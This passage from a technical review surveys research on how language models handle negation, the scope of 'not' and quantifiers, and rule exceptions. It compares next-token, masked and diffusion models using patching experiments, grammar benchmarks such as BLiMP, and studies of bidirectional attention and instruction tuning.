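Every method made the model change its answer far more often, but what it said instead depended heavily on the loss. When the loss only pushed the original answer down, the new answer was often not even the right type of thing. When the loss raised an alternative, the model fell back on a few stock answers. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because two of the methods also had alternative answers to learn from, and the unlikelihood loss had a much smaller weight.)

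So the choice of loss can change how a model handles "not" even when the questions stay the same. This evidence comes from later training on negated questions, which is different in kind from changing the pretraining objective. Still, since the amplifying method worked, pretraining and instruction tuning must have left Gemma with a response to "not" that points in roughly the right direction but is too small.

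### Negation heads in GPT-2 and a vector for finding "not"

Two smaller studies examined whether a single component or vector handles negation. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) looked for a negation circuit in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines a circuit as a part of the network's computation that is sufficient to produce a certain behaviour.

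Copying attention outputs from affirmative sentences about abilities (such as "can jump") into negated ones ("cannot jump") had the largest effects in layers 4 to 6, especially in one head in layer 5 and one in layer 4. Switching off randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. This is good evidence that a few heads in the middle of the network matter for these sentences.

It is much less clear what the heads do. The study's score is the log-probability of a target word after the affirmative text minus its log-probability after the negated text, and it counts a positive score as a failure. But if the target is "France" after "Paris is the capital of", a positive score means that "not" made "France" less likely, which is the correct response. Switching off the heads raised the score, so by that reading the model responded more to "not". Al Mofael and colleagues suggest that the heads may carry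 a preference for affirmative statements, so removing them can help the model respect the negation. On a separate set of natural sentences, switching off the heads changed the score only from 0.762 to 0.755. The heads could well interfere with negation rather than process it.

Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested whether a model can represent a negation task as a single vector, called a function vector. Researchers extract a function vector from a model's activations while it reads examples of a task. They then add the vector to the hidden states for a new input with no examples and check whether the model performs the task. This works for simple tasks such as giving the opposite of a word.

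Yanaka and Yamamoto extracted vectors from prompts with ten examples and applied them to unseen sentences from reviews. The best accuracy for identifying the negation cue was about 90% in GPT-J-6B and 80% in Qwen3-4B. The best accuracy for marking the cue's scope was between 0% and 50%, depending on the model and the answer format.

The high figures count only sentences that the model had solved with ten examples in the prompt. GPT-J solved 62.0% of the cue sentences that way, so its vector worked on about 56% of all of them, while a simple baseline solved 64.7%. The cue was also always "not", "no" or "n't", so a vector that made the model copy one of those three words would do well. Yanaka and Yamamoto's vector is therefore quite different from Yoon and colleagues' direction, which changes the answer to a question.

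### The evidence from BERT

Almost all work of this kind has used next-token models, with one early exception. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) reports patching experiments on negation in BERT. The experiments used MoNLI, a test that Truong and colleagues later gave to GPT-3, which checks whether a model handles the way "not" reverses an inference. For example, if children are holding flowers, they are holding plants, but if they are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers.

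After training on a standard inference dataset, BERT was right on 94.4% of the MoNLI pairs without "not" and 2.2% of the pairs with it. It was treating the negated pairs almost as if "not" were absent. Further training on some of the negated pairs raised its accuracy to 90.0% on pairs with new nouns. The same network trained only on negated MoNLI pairs reached 62.3% without pretraining and 96.7% with it. Masked pretraining had therefore given BERT something the task needs, probably knowledge of which nouns are broader than others, but had not taught it to reverse the inference after "not".

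Geiger and colleagues then asked whether the trained BERT followed a two-step procedure of working out which noun is broader, then reversing the result if there is a "not". They took the hidden state at the changed noun in layer 3, swapped it between every pair of examples, about 7 million swaps, and checked whether BERT then gave the answer the procedure would give. They found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples within which it did so for every swap. Chance would almost never produce a group larger than 20, but the largest group is under 4% of the 2,678 examples, so they say that BERT only partially follows the procedure.

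Geiger and colleagues note that swapping whole hidden states may be too coarse. A follow-up, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), uses the same task but searches for the relevant part of a hidden state. Yoon and colleagues also use this method. The BERT result shows that a masked model can learn to process "not" in an orderly way, but it can't show that masked pretraining produces that processing, because BERT learned it from labelled examples after pretraining.

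### The same test on masked and diffusion models

No published study appears to have traced negation through a masked diffusion model, or through a masked model without further training, but studies of other topics show how to do it. BERT forms its answer at the mask symbol. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) reports that changing the hidden state there, in the middle layers, altered whether the model chose a singular or plural verb. Probes could read the relevant information at every layer, but changing the hidden state had the expected effect only in the middle layers.

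Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, adapted patching to LLaDA and Dream. They put mask symbols after a prompt about a fact, added noise to the subject's tokens, restored one hidden state at a time, and read the answer at the first mask symbol. The subject's last token, in the early to middle layers, mattered most for recalling the fact, as in the next-token models LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5. But the effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts that both kinds of model predicted with equal confidence. In a similar experiment, *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that the subject's hidden states mattered most until about layers 25 to 28, where the mask symbol's hidden states became more important.

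The Ettin pairs would be the best place to start studying negation. Both models in a pair would get the prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", with one mask symbol added at the end for the masked model. Researchers could first measure accuracy and sensitivity, which requires no patching. If the masked model were much less sensitive than its partner, its training would have affected whether "not" registers at all. If the two were equally sensitive but one was more accurate, the difference would lie in how strongly "frog" competes with correct answers.

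They could then save the hidden states for the "indeed" version and copy them into the "not" version, one position and layer at a time. If the masked model showed an effect at "amphibian" in the early layers and at the mask symbol in later ones, the effect of "not" would be following the route that Zhou and colleagues found, and that route would not depend on next-token training. An effect at "animal", which comes before "not", would reveal a route that a causal mask rules out. Because diffusion models have no causal mask, *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) looks for useful directions at earlier positions in the prompt as well as at the last one.

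Copying any single hidden state might also have little effect while copying many together reverses the answer. The masked model would then be using "not" but storing the information in several places, as Park and Jo's weaker peaks suggest for facts. A researcher who copied only one state at a time could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use "not". Blocking attention also needs to be checked on masked models, because the method assumes that inactive heads attend to the first token, and Zhou and colleagues confirmed this only for next-token models.

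When a diffusion model's answer is longer than one token, the researcher has to apply the patch at every step, as with a probe. Park and Jo's edits to facts worked well for one-token answers but failed more often as answers got longer, because they had prepared the edits with the whole answer masked, whereas after the first step the model was working from a partly filled-in answer. A patch that removes the effect of "not" at the first step could fail at the second for the same reason.

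The choice of diffusion model would also affect what the result means. Dream began as a copy of Qwen2.5, so if it processed "not" the same way, it might have inherited the mechanism. A different mechanism in Dream would be more informative, because later training must have caused the change. If LLaDA shared Qwen2.5's mechanism, however, that would be good evidence that other objectives can produce it, while a difference could come from LLaDA's data or architecture.

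## Can models tell which words a negation or quantifier governs?

"Tell customers not to return the order" and "Do not tell customers to return the order" use almost the same words, but an assistant should send a message in the first case and stay silent in the second. The difference comes from the scope of "not", which covers "return" in the first instruction and "tell" in the second. A model could react strongly to "not", as the models in the previous section did, and still confuse these instructions.

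Most research on scope tests grammar rather than instructions, because some words are acceptable only inside the scope of a negation or a similar expression.

### Scoring a pair of sentences

Linguists call words like "any" and "ever" negative polarity items. They normally have to fall within the scope of a negation or a similar expression, called a licensor. Warstadt, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language*, illustrate the rule with three sentences. "Mary hasn't eaten any cookies" is acceptable. "Mary has eaten any cookies" isn't, because it has no negation. "Any cookies haven't been eaten" is also unacceptable, because "any" lies outside the scope of the negation. "Not" is the best-known licensor, but "rarely", "only", "if" and questions can also license polarity items.

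A model that rejects the second sentence has noticed that the licensor is missing. Only the third tests scope. A cleaner test of scope uses the same words in both sentences, as in this pair from Warstadt and colleagues:

1. Those boys wonder whether the doctors ever went to an art gallery.
2. Those boys ever wonder whether the doctors went to an art gallery.

The licensor is "whether", and its scope is the clause that follows it. "Ever" is inside that clause in the first sentence and outside it in the second, so a model that tracks scope should give the first a higher score. Next-token and masked models compute their scores differently. A next-token model's score is the log-probability of the sentence, which is the next-token loss with its sign reversed. A masked model can't compute this, so researchers hide one word at a time and add up the log-probabilities of the hidden words:

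$$S_{\text{PLL}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the sentence with only word $i$ hidden. The result is called the pseudo-log-likelihood, because it isn't the log-probability of anything. It takes twelve passes for this sentence, where a next-token model needs one. (The method would also work for a masked diffusion model.)

For the next-token model, "Those boys" contributes the same amount to both scores. If the model gives "ever" a probability of 1 in 200 after "Those boys wonder whether the doctors" and 1 in 5,000 after "Those boys", that word puts the first sentence ahead by 3.2. But the other nine words also have different contexts in the two sentences, and together they could outweigh this lead for reasons unrelated to scope.

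When the masked model predicts "ever", its input includes "whether" in both sentences. If it had learned only that "ever" tends to occur in sentences with "whether", it would miss the error. The next-token model predicts "ever" in the second sentence before it reaches "whether", so it can get the pair right even if it has learned only that "ever" needs a licensor somewhere before it. A sentence such as "Customers who did not complain have ever returned" is a harder test for a next-token model, because "not" comes before "ever" but its scope has already ended.

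The scoring also penalizes some errors differently for next-token and masked models. In "Mary has eaten any cookies", a next-token model assigns low probability mainly to "any". A masked model can assign low probability to both "any" and "has", where "hasn't" would fit better. Differences between the two kinds of model on such pairs may therefore come partly from the scoring.

### Five tests of BERT

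Warstadt and colleagues generated 136,000 sentences with nine types of licensor and tested BERT on them in five ways. In three of the tests, they first trained BERT further to label sentences as acceptable or unacceptable.

| Test | Further training of BERT | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Label each sentence | yes | Perfect on types of licensor seen in training, much worse on some unseen ones |
| Label both sentences of a pair correctly | yes | Near perfect when the polarity item changes, worse for the licensor and for scope |
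| Score the acceptable sentence of a pair higher | yes | Near perfect for all three |
| Fill in a masked word | no | 76% to 93% for the polarity item, much more variable for the licensor, scope not tested |
| Probe the sentence's representation | with and without | Without it, near perfect for the licensor and inconsistent for scope |

The second and third tests use the same classifier and the same pairs. If the classifier rates the two sentences of a pair 90% and 70% likely to be acceptable, it passes the third test but fails the second, because it labels both as acceptable. The third test is much like Zhou and colleagues' measure of sensitivity to "not", which a model can satisfy with a small shift in the right direction.

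A model may sometimes fail the second test because the label is doubtful. When Warstadt and colleagues asked native speakers to rate 500 of the sentences, the speakers agreed with the labels 82.8% of the time. For quantifiers such as "every", they accepted only 55% of the sentences labeled acceptable.

None of this clearly shows that masked pretraining teaches scope. BERT achieved its near-perfect result only after training on thousands of labelled sentences. The masked-word test required no such training, but it couldn't test scope because it compares two sentences that differ in a single word, and moving "ever" changes more than one. The only remaining evidence is the probe, which gave BERT its weakest result on scope. A simple baseline that ignored word order also detected licensors almost perfectly, so BERT's success at detecting them may not involve grammar.

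### The logic behind "any"

Many licensors reverse inferences between general and specific terms, as "not" does in the MoNLI test. For example, "Nobody ate cookies" implies "Nobody ate chocolate cookies". Linguists call such contexts downward monotone.

*Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* (Jumelet, Denić and colleagues, 2021) tested whether next-token models pick up this property. The models were LSTMs, an older kind of network without attention, trained on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia. A probe on the hidden state just before the polarity item could tell downward monotone contexts from others 97% of the time. When the researchers removed every sentence with a polarity item from the training text and trained new models, the probe was still right 95% of the time. These new models had therefore learned to group the contexts without seeing "any" or "ever".

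They also found signs that the models use this grouping. When they compared the probe's weights with the vectors the model uses to score each of the 50,000 words in its vocabulary, eleven polarity items had a median rank of 9 in similarity to the probe. In another experiment, they removed polarity items from one type of context at a time, so that a model might read "Mary rarely ate cookies" but never "Mary rarely ate any cookies". Across the nine types, average accuracy on the affected context fell from 82% to 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models could mostly extend the rule to a licensor they had never seen with a polarity item.

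These pairs swapped the licensor, for example "rarely" for "sometimes", so they test the property but not its scope. Jumelet and colleagues also leave open whether the models have learned the inferences themselves or something else that the contexts share. BERT and GPT-3 did badly on these inferences in MoNLI, so a model can place "any" correctly and still be unable to draw the inference that explains where "any" can go. BERT's failure, however, may come from its inference training rather than its pretraining.

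Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, patched activations in next-token transformers while they processed eight types of licensor. For questions and similar constructions that link a word like "who" to a gap later in the sentence, the same few attention heads contributed most each time. For polarity items, the important components differed from one licensor to another. With "no", for instance, the information reached the last word in earlier layers.

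Kumon and Yanaka take this as evidence against a single mechanism based on monotonicity. But the two findings may be compatible, because different heads could respond to "no" and "if" and still write similar information into the hidden state. A probe would detect only that information.

### Models trained on the same small corpus

BLiMP is a large set of sentence pairs that tests twelve areas of English grammar, including polarity items and quantifiers. The 7,000 polarity item pairs all use "ever". Some test scope, and others test whether a licensor is present. The quantifier pairs cover two narrower rules. The first is that phrases such as "at least" can't appear in the scope of a negation, which makes "No manager approved at least six refunds" odd. The second rules out sentences such as "There was every refund on the list".

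The BabyLM challenge, a competition to train models on no more than 10 or 100 million words, uses BLiMP as one of its tests, which allows objectives to be compared on the same text. *Not all layers are equally as important* (Charpentier and Samuel, 2023) reports separate scores for each part of BLiMP. OPT, RoBERTa and T5 were the organizers' baselines. LTG-BERT is a masked model designed for small corpora, and ELC-BERT is Charpentier and Samuel's modified version of it.

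| Model | Objective | Polarity items, 10M words | Quantifiers, 10M words | Polarity items, 100M words | Quantifiers, 100M words | BLiMP average, 100M words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | next-token | 46.7 | 59.6 | 51.6 | 74.5 | 75.3 |
| RoBERTa | masked | 55.9 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 70.3 | 75.1 |
| T5 | encoder-decoder | 47.8 | 61.2 | 45.6 | 34.2 | 56.0 |
| LTG-BERT | masked | – | – | 84.4 | 72.2 | 85.8 |
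| ELC-BERT | masked | 79.4 | 75.2 | 83.5 | 70.2 | 85.3 |

With 100 million words, OPT and RoBERTa had almost the same average, but RoBERTa scored 14.7 points higher on polarity items. That looks like an advantage for masked prediction. But LTG-BERT, which is also a masked model, beat RoBERTa by another 18.1 points on the same text, so details of architecture and training matter at least as much as the gap between OPT and RoBERTa. On quantifiers, the masked baseline was ahead with 10 million words and behind with 100 million. (T5's 34.2% is well below chance, which suggests a problem with its training or scoring rather than a lack of knowledge.)

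OPT scored close to chance on polarity items, but this can't be a general limit of next-token prediction on a small corpus, because Jumelet and colleagues' LSTMs did far better after training on a similar amount of text. Jumelet and colleagues compared only the probability of the polarity item, since the other words can distort the sentence's total probability. They suggest that earlier studies found LSTMs below chance partly because those studies scored whole sentences.

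*BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a newer test built mostly from natural sentences, scores whole sentences. A small next-token model trained on 100 megabytes of English got 86.3%. Twelve larger next-token models all scored at least 98.1% on the 212 English pairs, while a model that looks at only five words at a time scored 62.3%. Across the 33 languages, accuracy fell as the distance between licensor and polarity item grew, though less so in larger models. Because these pairs remove or replace the licensor, the near-perfect scores provide little evidence about how models handle scope.

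Charpentier and Samuel (2024) made a better-controlled comparison in *GPT or BERT*. They trained one architecture, GPT-BERT, on next-token prediction, on masked prediction and on mixtures of the two. As in their later, larger dual-objective model, the hidden state at each position predicts the following word under both objectives. At test time, with a fully visible attention mask, the best BLiMP average came from one part next-token to seven parts masked training. With a causal mask, more balanced mixtures did best. Training on both objectives therefore seems to help with grammar in general under either mask.

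Whether it helps with scope is unknown, because Charpentier and Samuel published only the BLiMP average for each mixture. Separate scores are available only for the final model, which was trained with one part next-token prediction to fifteen parts masked prediction. Trained on 100 million words, it scored 85.2% on polarity items and 76.4% on quantifiers. LTG-BERT's scores are similar, but the two models were trained on partly different text. Charpentier and Samuel could easily publish the polarity scores for every mixture, since computing the average already requires them.

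Even then, the comparison would depend on a setting called temperature, which makes a model's probabilities more or less extreme. It can change which sentence of a pair scores higher, because it changes how much one very unlikely word counts compared with several slightly unlikely ones. Choosing the best temperature raised masked scores by about 2% on average and made almost no difference to next-token scores. Charpentier and Samuel therefore report each model at its own best temperature.

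### Sentences with two readings

Sometimes the grammar doesn't settle the scope. "Every request was not approved" can mean that the clerk approved none of the requests or that the clerk didn't approve all of them:

$$\forall x\,[\text{request}(x) \rightarrow \neg\,\text{approved}(x)] \qquad\qquad \neg\,\forall x\,[\text{request}(x) \rightarrow \text{approved}(x)]$$

The first reading, called surface scope, follows the order of the words. The second is inverse scope, as in "All that glitters is not gold". Suppose an assistant is told "If every request was not approved, email the manager", and the clerk approved one of three requests. The assistant should send the email only under the second reading.

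In *Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models*, Kamath, Schuster and colleagues (2024) tested whether next-token models choose the reading that people prefer. They collected 153 sentences, mostly from logic puzzles, that at least 75% of people had read the same way. They gave the model each sentence with two statements, one for each reading, and the model picked the likelier statement. As a control, they removed the sentence and left only the statements.

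People chose the majority's reading 90% of the time, and the best models did about as well. Among the weaker models, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 58% with the sentence and 67% in the control without it, so it was judging which statement was more plausible in general. The 13-billion version scored 71% with the sentence and 63% without it, but 71% is still slightly below the 73% that a model would get by always choosing surface scope. Only 11 of the 153 sentences involved negation, although a larger version of the dataset has 184 out of 837.

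A second experiment tested whether models detect both readings. "Bachi usually meets two professors" can continue with "He likes those two professors" or "It's a different pair each time", and each continuation fits only one reading. Several models responded to such continuations much as people did.

Other tests found less flexibility. Fang, Li and Cong report in *Understanding Quantifier Scope with Large Language Models* that most models prefer surface scope. *Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs* (2023) had models translate ambiguous sentences into logic. The models tended to produce one reading and never the other. Their scope preferences matched people's overall but, unlike people's, mostly didn't change with the vocabulary. An assistant that behaved this way would probably act on one reading of an ambiguous instruction without indicating that another was possible.

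Misreading what a negation governs can have serious consequences in a safety rule. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) discusses the requirement "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area". It describes one reading in which each rover has some hazardous area that it will never enter, and another in which all rovers avoid the same one. Under either reading, a rover could avoid a single hazardous area and enter all the others. The rule bans every hazardous area, as its writer presumably intended, only if "never" governs "a hazardous area". "No rover may enter any hazardous area" is much harder to misread.

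None of these studies compares pretraining objectives. Kamath and colleagues chose next-token models because people use them most. They mention an earlier test of RoBERTa, a masked model, but RoBERTa had first been trained on labelled examples of the task.

### Applying scope when acting

A model can do well on polarity items by learning where "ever" usually appears, and most instructions contain no polarity item. Asking a model to mark the scope is a more direct test. Yanaka and Yamamoto used four answer formats: copying out the words in the scope, bracketing them, giving only the last one, or labelling every word 0 or 1. A model that recognizes scope should succeed in all four, but the success of their function vectors varied with the format. Even a model that marks the scope correctly may not obey the instruction.

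*Not What You Meant* (2026) comes closer to testing action, but it varies what a negation means rather than which words it governs. The models had to apply a stated interpretation of "not" to a set of rules. Suppose a rule allows a refund if the customer has not complained, and the records don't mention complaints. Under a closed-world interpretation, anything the records don't support counts as false, so the refund is allowed. Under an open-world interpretation, it is unknown whether the customer complained.

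The strongest open-source model scored between 59% and 74% on the four interpretations tested. Every open-source model was sensitive to the order of the rules in more than half the cases where the order made no logical difference. But two frontier models scored 100% on the main set. As far as is publicly known, they were also pretrained to predict the next token, so next-token pretraining doesn't prevent a model from applying a stated interpretation reliably.

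Researchers could test whether the same models' grammatical knowledge of scope carries over to action. The Ettin pairs would again be suitable, but they are not instruction-tuned, so the test would have to use questions instead of commands. Both models in a pair could read "The clerk told customers not to return the order" or "The clerk did not tell customers to return the order", then fill in "yes" or "no" to answer "Did the clerk give the customers an instruction?". If the masked models did better on polarity items but no better on these questions, their advantage would be limited to grammar.

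## Does reading in one direction limit how an instruction is represented?

People often state an exception after the thing it applies to, as in "Refund the order unless it is flagged". Under a causal mask, the hidden states of "Refund the order" can't reflect that exception. This limit follows from how the mask works, whereas most of the differences between objectives described so far have to be established by experiment. Experiments are still needed to find out whether the limit affects what a model does.

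### What a causal mask rules out

Let $h_i^{\ell}$ be the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, and let $h_i^{0}$ be the starting vector, which depends only on the token $x_i$ and its position. Under a causal mask, each layer computes a token's new state from its own old state and those of earlier tokens:

$$h_i^{\ell+1} = F_\ell\big(h_1^{\ell}, \dots, h_i^{\ell}\big)$$

Suppose that at layer $\ell$ every state depends only on its own token and earlier ones. The formula contains nothing from beyond position $i$, so the same is true at layer $\ell+1$. It is true at the start, so it is true at every layer:

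$$h_i^{\ell}(x_1, \dots, x_n) = h_i^{\ell}(x_1, \dots, x_i)$$

With a causal mask, each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. *ENTP* (Ewer, Chae and colleagues, 2024) proves this as part of a comparison of causal and fully visible masks. A causal model therefore produces identical hidden states for the first three words of "Refund the order unless it is flagged" and "Refund the order because it is flagged", regardless of how many layers it has or how long it was trained.

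Putting the exception first lets the hidden states of later words reflect it, but the exception's own hidden states then can't reflect the rest of the instruction. The table shows how much of each sentence a hidden state can reflect under a causal mask.

| Hidden state of | "Refund the order unless it is flagged" | "Unless it is flagged, refund the order" |
|---|---|---|
| "refund" | "Refund" | "Unless it is flagged, refund" |
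| "order" | "Refund the order" | the whole sentence |
| "it" | "Refund the order unless it" | "Unless it" |
| "flagged" | the whole sentence | "Unless it is flagged" |

In the second version, the state of "refund" can reflect the exception, but the state of "it" can't reflect what "it" refers to. With a fully visible or prefix mask, every state in both versions can reflect the whole sentence.

In a next-token model, a probe on "refund" in the first version can only guess whether an exception follows, based on how often such instructions continue with one. Copying the hidden state at "refund" from the "because" version into the "unless" version would change nothing. Zhou and colleagues found that attention carries information about "not" to the word it negates within the first few layers, but attention can't do this for an exception that comes after the word it affects. If a masked model did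 better than a next-token model on such a probe, the result would only confirm that the attention mask keeps the next-token model from seeing later words.

### Where the model can make the correction

At "flagged", the model can attend to all the earlier words, combine them, and store something like "refund only if not flagged" at that position. The token where the answer begins can then attend to this combined version, so the exception doesn't have to be represented at "refund". One possible difficulty is that later tokens can still attend to the states of "Refund the order", which were computed without the exception, so the model has to give more weight to the correction than to the original command.

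Ewer and colleagues prove that a single-layer model with fixed parameters gives the same output at the last token whether its attention mask is causal or fully visible, because that token attends to the whole input either way. With two or more layers, causal and fully visible models can each compute some functions that the other can't reproduce exactly. The proofs allow arbitrary numerical inputs and don't show how closely one kind can approximate the other.

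They also designed a task called Count3 that suits the fully visible mask. Given a list of $n$ whole numbers, the model has to count the pairs that add up to a multiple of $n$ when combined with the last number. If a plausible but unproved conjecture about the task's difficulty holds, a causal model needs more layers as the list gets longer, while a fully visible model needs only a fixed number. In their experiments, small causal models and a model with a prefix mask failed to learn the task, but a fully visible model learned it almost perfectly.

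Count3 is a poor model of a refund rule, however, because it requires the model to compare every pair in a list, while an exception requires it to link two phrases. The fully visible model also did far more computation than the causal one, because it recomputed all its hidden states for every new number. Ewer and colleagues show that a causal model could solve Count3 if it wrote out enough intermediate steps before answering.

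The same recomputation lets researchers change the mask while keeping the next-token objective, which the paired experiments described earlier couldn't do. Ewer and colleagues gave the fully visible model only the text so far and recomputed from scratch for each new token, so the input never contained the answer. Its loss on ordinary web text was 4.65, against 4.71 for a causal model, and it made fewer errors on a shortened pronoun test (39% against 44%). These are small differences between small models, but they suggest that two-way reading helps a little even when the training objective is the same.

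### Crossing the mask with the loss

*What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022) reports a much larger experiment. Each model was trained on 168 billion tokens, then tuned on a mixture of tasks written as prompts, an early form of instruction tuning. The single-stack models had 4.8 billion parameters, and the encoder-decoder models had 11 billion but used about as much computation. The table gives average accuracy on a broad group of tasks, where guessing scores 32.9%, and a smaller group from the T0 project, where guessing scores 41.7%.

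| Architecture and pretraining loss | Broad group, before tuning | Broad group, after tuning | T0 group, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mask, next-token | 44.2 | 50.4 | 51.4 |
| Prefix mask, prefix loss | 43.5 | 48.9 | 54.0 |
| Encoder-decoder, prefix loss | 39.9 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| Causal mask, span corruption | – | 47.1 | 50.3 |
| Prefix mask, span corruption | – | 51.0 | 55.2 |
| Encoder-decoder, span corruption | – | 51.3 | 60.6 |

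The causal next-token model was best before tuning, and the encoder-decoder model trained on span corruption was best afterwards. (The experiment did not include a full test of the span-corruption models before tuning, because early versions scored close to chance.)

The two single-stack models trained on span corruption are the most useful comparison for this question. They had the same size and training text, and differed only in whether they could read the input in both directions. Reading in both directions added 3.9 points on the broad group and 4.9 on the T0 group. With the other two losses, the model with the prefix mask scored 1.5 points lower on one group and 2.6 higher on the other, but it had trained on only half as many target tokens.

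The benefit seems to depend on when the model starts reading in both directions. A next-token model that switched to a prefix mask only for the tuning stage scored 52.3% and 52.0% on the two groups, compared with 51.3% and 52.1% for one that kept its causal mask. A third model, which had the same total pretraining but used span corruption with a prefix mask for the last 51 billion tokens, scored 52.3% and 54.9%. That stage changed the loss as well as the mask, so either could explain the 2.9-point gain over the first model on the T0 group.

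### Before and after instruction tuning

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, made a newer comparison at five model sizes. They trained single-stack models on next-token prediction and encoder-decoder models on the prefix loss, using 1.6 trillion tokens of text and roughly equal parameter counts. They then tuned all the models on FLAN, a collection of more than 1,800 tasks written as instructions. They also tuned the single-stack models a second way, with a mask that let the prompt's tokens attend to one another in both directions. The table gives average scores on 13 tasks, with no examples in the prompt.

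| Model | 150M | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder, before tuning | 18.1 | 18.8 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 20.0 |
| Single stack, before tuning | 21.1 | 24.4 | 26.3 | 28.1 | 31.1 |
| Encoder-decoder, tuned | 31.2 | 48.6 | 50.2 | 55.6 | 59.7 |
| Single stack, tuned | 30.0 | 43.7 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| Single stack, tuned with two-way prompt | 33.7 | 50.1 | 56.2 | 58.1 | 63.0 |

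At 8 billion parameters, the single-stack model led the encoder-decoder model by 11 points before tuning and trailed it by about one point afterwards. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the early lead arose mostly because the tests resemble next-token prediction. The 8-billion encoder-decoder model predicted ordinary text about as well as the 4-billion single-stack model but scored 8 points lower on the tasks, which gives their explanation some support.

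They also suggest that the encoder-decoder models may have needed a different kind of prompt. In *Bidirectional Language Models Are Also Few-Shot Learners*, Patel, Li and colleagues (2022) tested mT5, an encoder-decoder model trained on span corruption. When they asked it to fill in a whole Russian-to-English translation at once, it scored 5.6 on a standard measure of translation quality. When they kept only the first word of each attempt, added it to the prompt and asked again, it scored 26.9 with the same parameters. Zhang and colleagues' models were trained on long continuations rather than short gaps, so this method might not help them, but the example shows that a low score before tuning can be misleading.

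Instruction tuning therefore removes most of the gap between the two architectures, but not the benefit of two-way reading. At every size, the single-stack model did about 2 to 6 points better when it was tuned to read the prompt in both directions. With worked examples in the prompt, it did better at four of the five sizes and 1.3 points worse at the other. The two versions at each size start from the same pretrained model, so the gain can't come from pretraining.

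Switching the mask at the tuning stage helped here but not in the 2022 experiment, and it is unclear why. Zhang and colleagues tuned for 190,000 steps, compared with 10,000 in the earlier experiment. The steps were not the same size, but a longer tuning stage may have given the models time to adapt to the new mask.

The averages also hide differences between tasks. The encoder-decoder models did much better on ANLI, a difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another, while the single-stack models did better on the science questions in ARC. The masked models in Ettin also had their advantage on an inference test. Two-way reading may therefore matter most when a model has to compare statements, such as a rule and its exception, though ANLI doesn't test exceptions separately.

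### Adding two-way reading to an existing model

Prefix language models had seen little use by 2022, and most language models still read prompts with a causal mask, partly because it is more efficient. Next-token training can use every token as a target, while the prefix loss uses about half. A causal model can also store its vectors for earlier text and reuse them. In a conversation, a prefix model that treats each new message as part of the prompt has to recompute its vectors for the earlier messages, because those vectors can now include information from the new one. Several groups have therefore tried to get two-way reading from models that can still generate text like ordinary next-token models.

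Samuel and Charpentier trained 50 models with 470 million parameters on a weighted sum of the next-token and diffusion losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{diffusion}}$$

Samuel and Charpentier pretrained their models with both masks. Without training them further, they then let the models read each prompt in both directions and score the answers left to right. For most mixtures of the two losses, this raised the average score over nine tasks by just over one point. Mixing the losses also did little harm to performance. When the training text was not repeated, a model trained with a weight of 1/64 on the diffusion loss averaged 26.9, compared with 26.1 for a pure next-token model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.

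In *Bitune*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2024) started instead with models already trained to predict the next token. Their method processes the prompt twice, once with a causal mask and once with a fully visible one. It mixes the two sets of vectors in proportions learned for each layer, and the model generates its answer from the mixture. They tuned five models on about 10,000 instructions and tested them on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The average gain over ordinary tuning ranged from 0.1 points for Gemma-7B to 4.0 for Gemma-2B.

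Reading twice also adds parameters, which might explain the gain. Kopiczko and colleagues tested this on two of the models by changing one part of the method at a time.

| How the model reads the prompt | Gemma-2B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Once, causal mask | 45.7 | 70.4 |
| Once, fully visible mask | 47.9 | 71.9 |
| Twice, both causal | 46.9 | 71.1 |
| Twice, second time right to left | 46.7 | 71.4 |
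| Twice, second time fully visible | 49.7 | 72.7 |

Changing only the mask added 2.2 and 1.5 points. In the two-pass version, it added 2.8 and 1.6 points over two causal passes, so the extra parameters can't account for the whole gain. Kopiczko and colleagues used only about 10,000 examples, so a short tuning stage can't fully explain why the 2022 experiment found no benefit.

The right-to-left pass helps test the explanation because the state for "refund" can include information from the exception that follows. If access to later words were enough, this pass should have helped almost as much as the fully visible pass, but its results barely differed from those of a second causal pass. Perhaps a word's state has to combine what comes before and after it, or perhaps 10,000 examples were too few for models to adapt to reading backwards.

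*Project Ariadne* (Morgunov and Batista, 2026) reports a negative result from chemistry, using a small transformer trained to plan how to make a molecule from ingredients that chemists can buy. The prompt can include a constraint, such as a required starting material, so the task is closer to following a specification than the multiple-choice tests are. The paper compares two versions of the model, one with a causal mask over the prompt and one with a two-way mask, both trained only to predict the plan.

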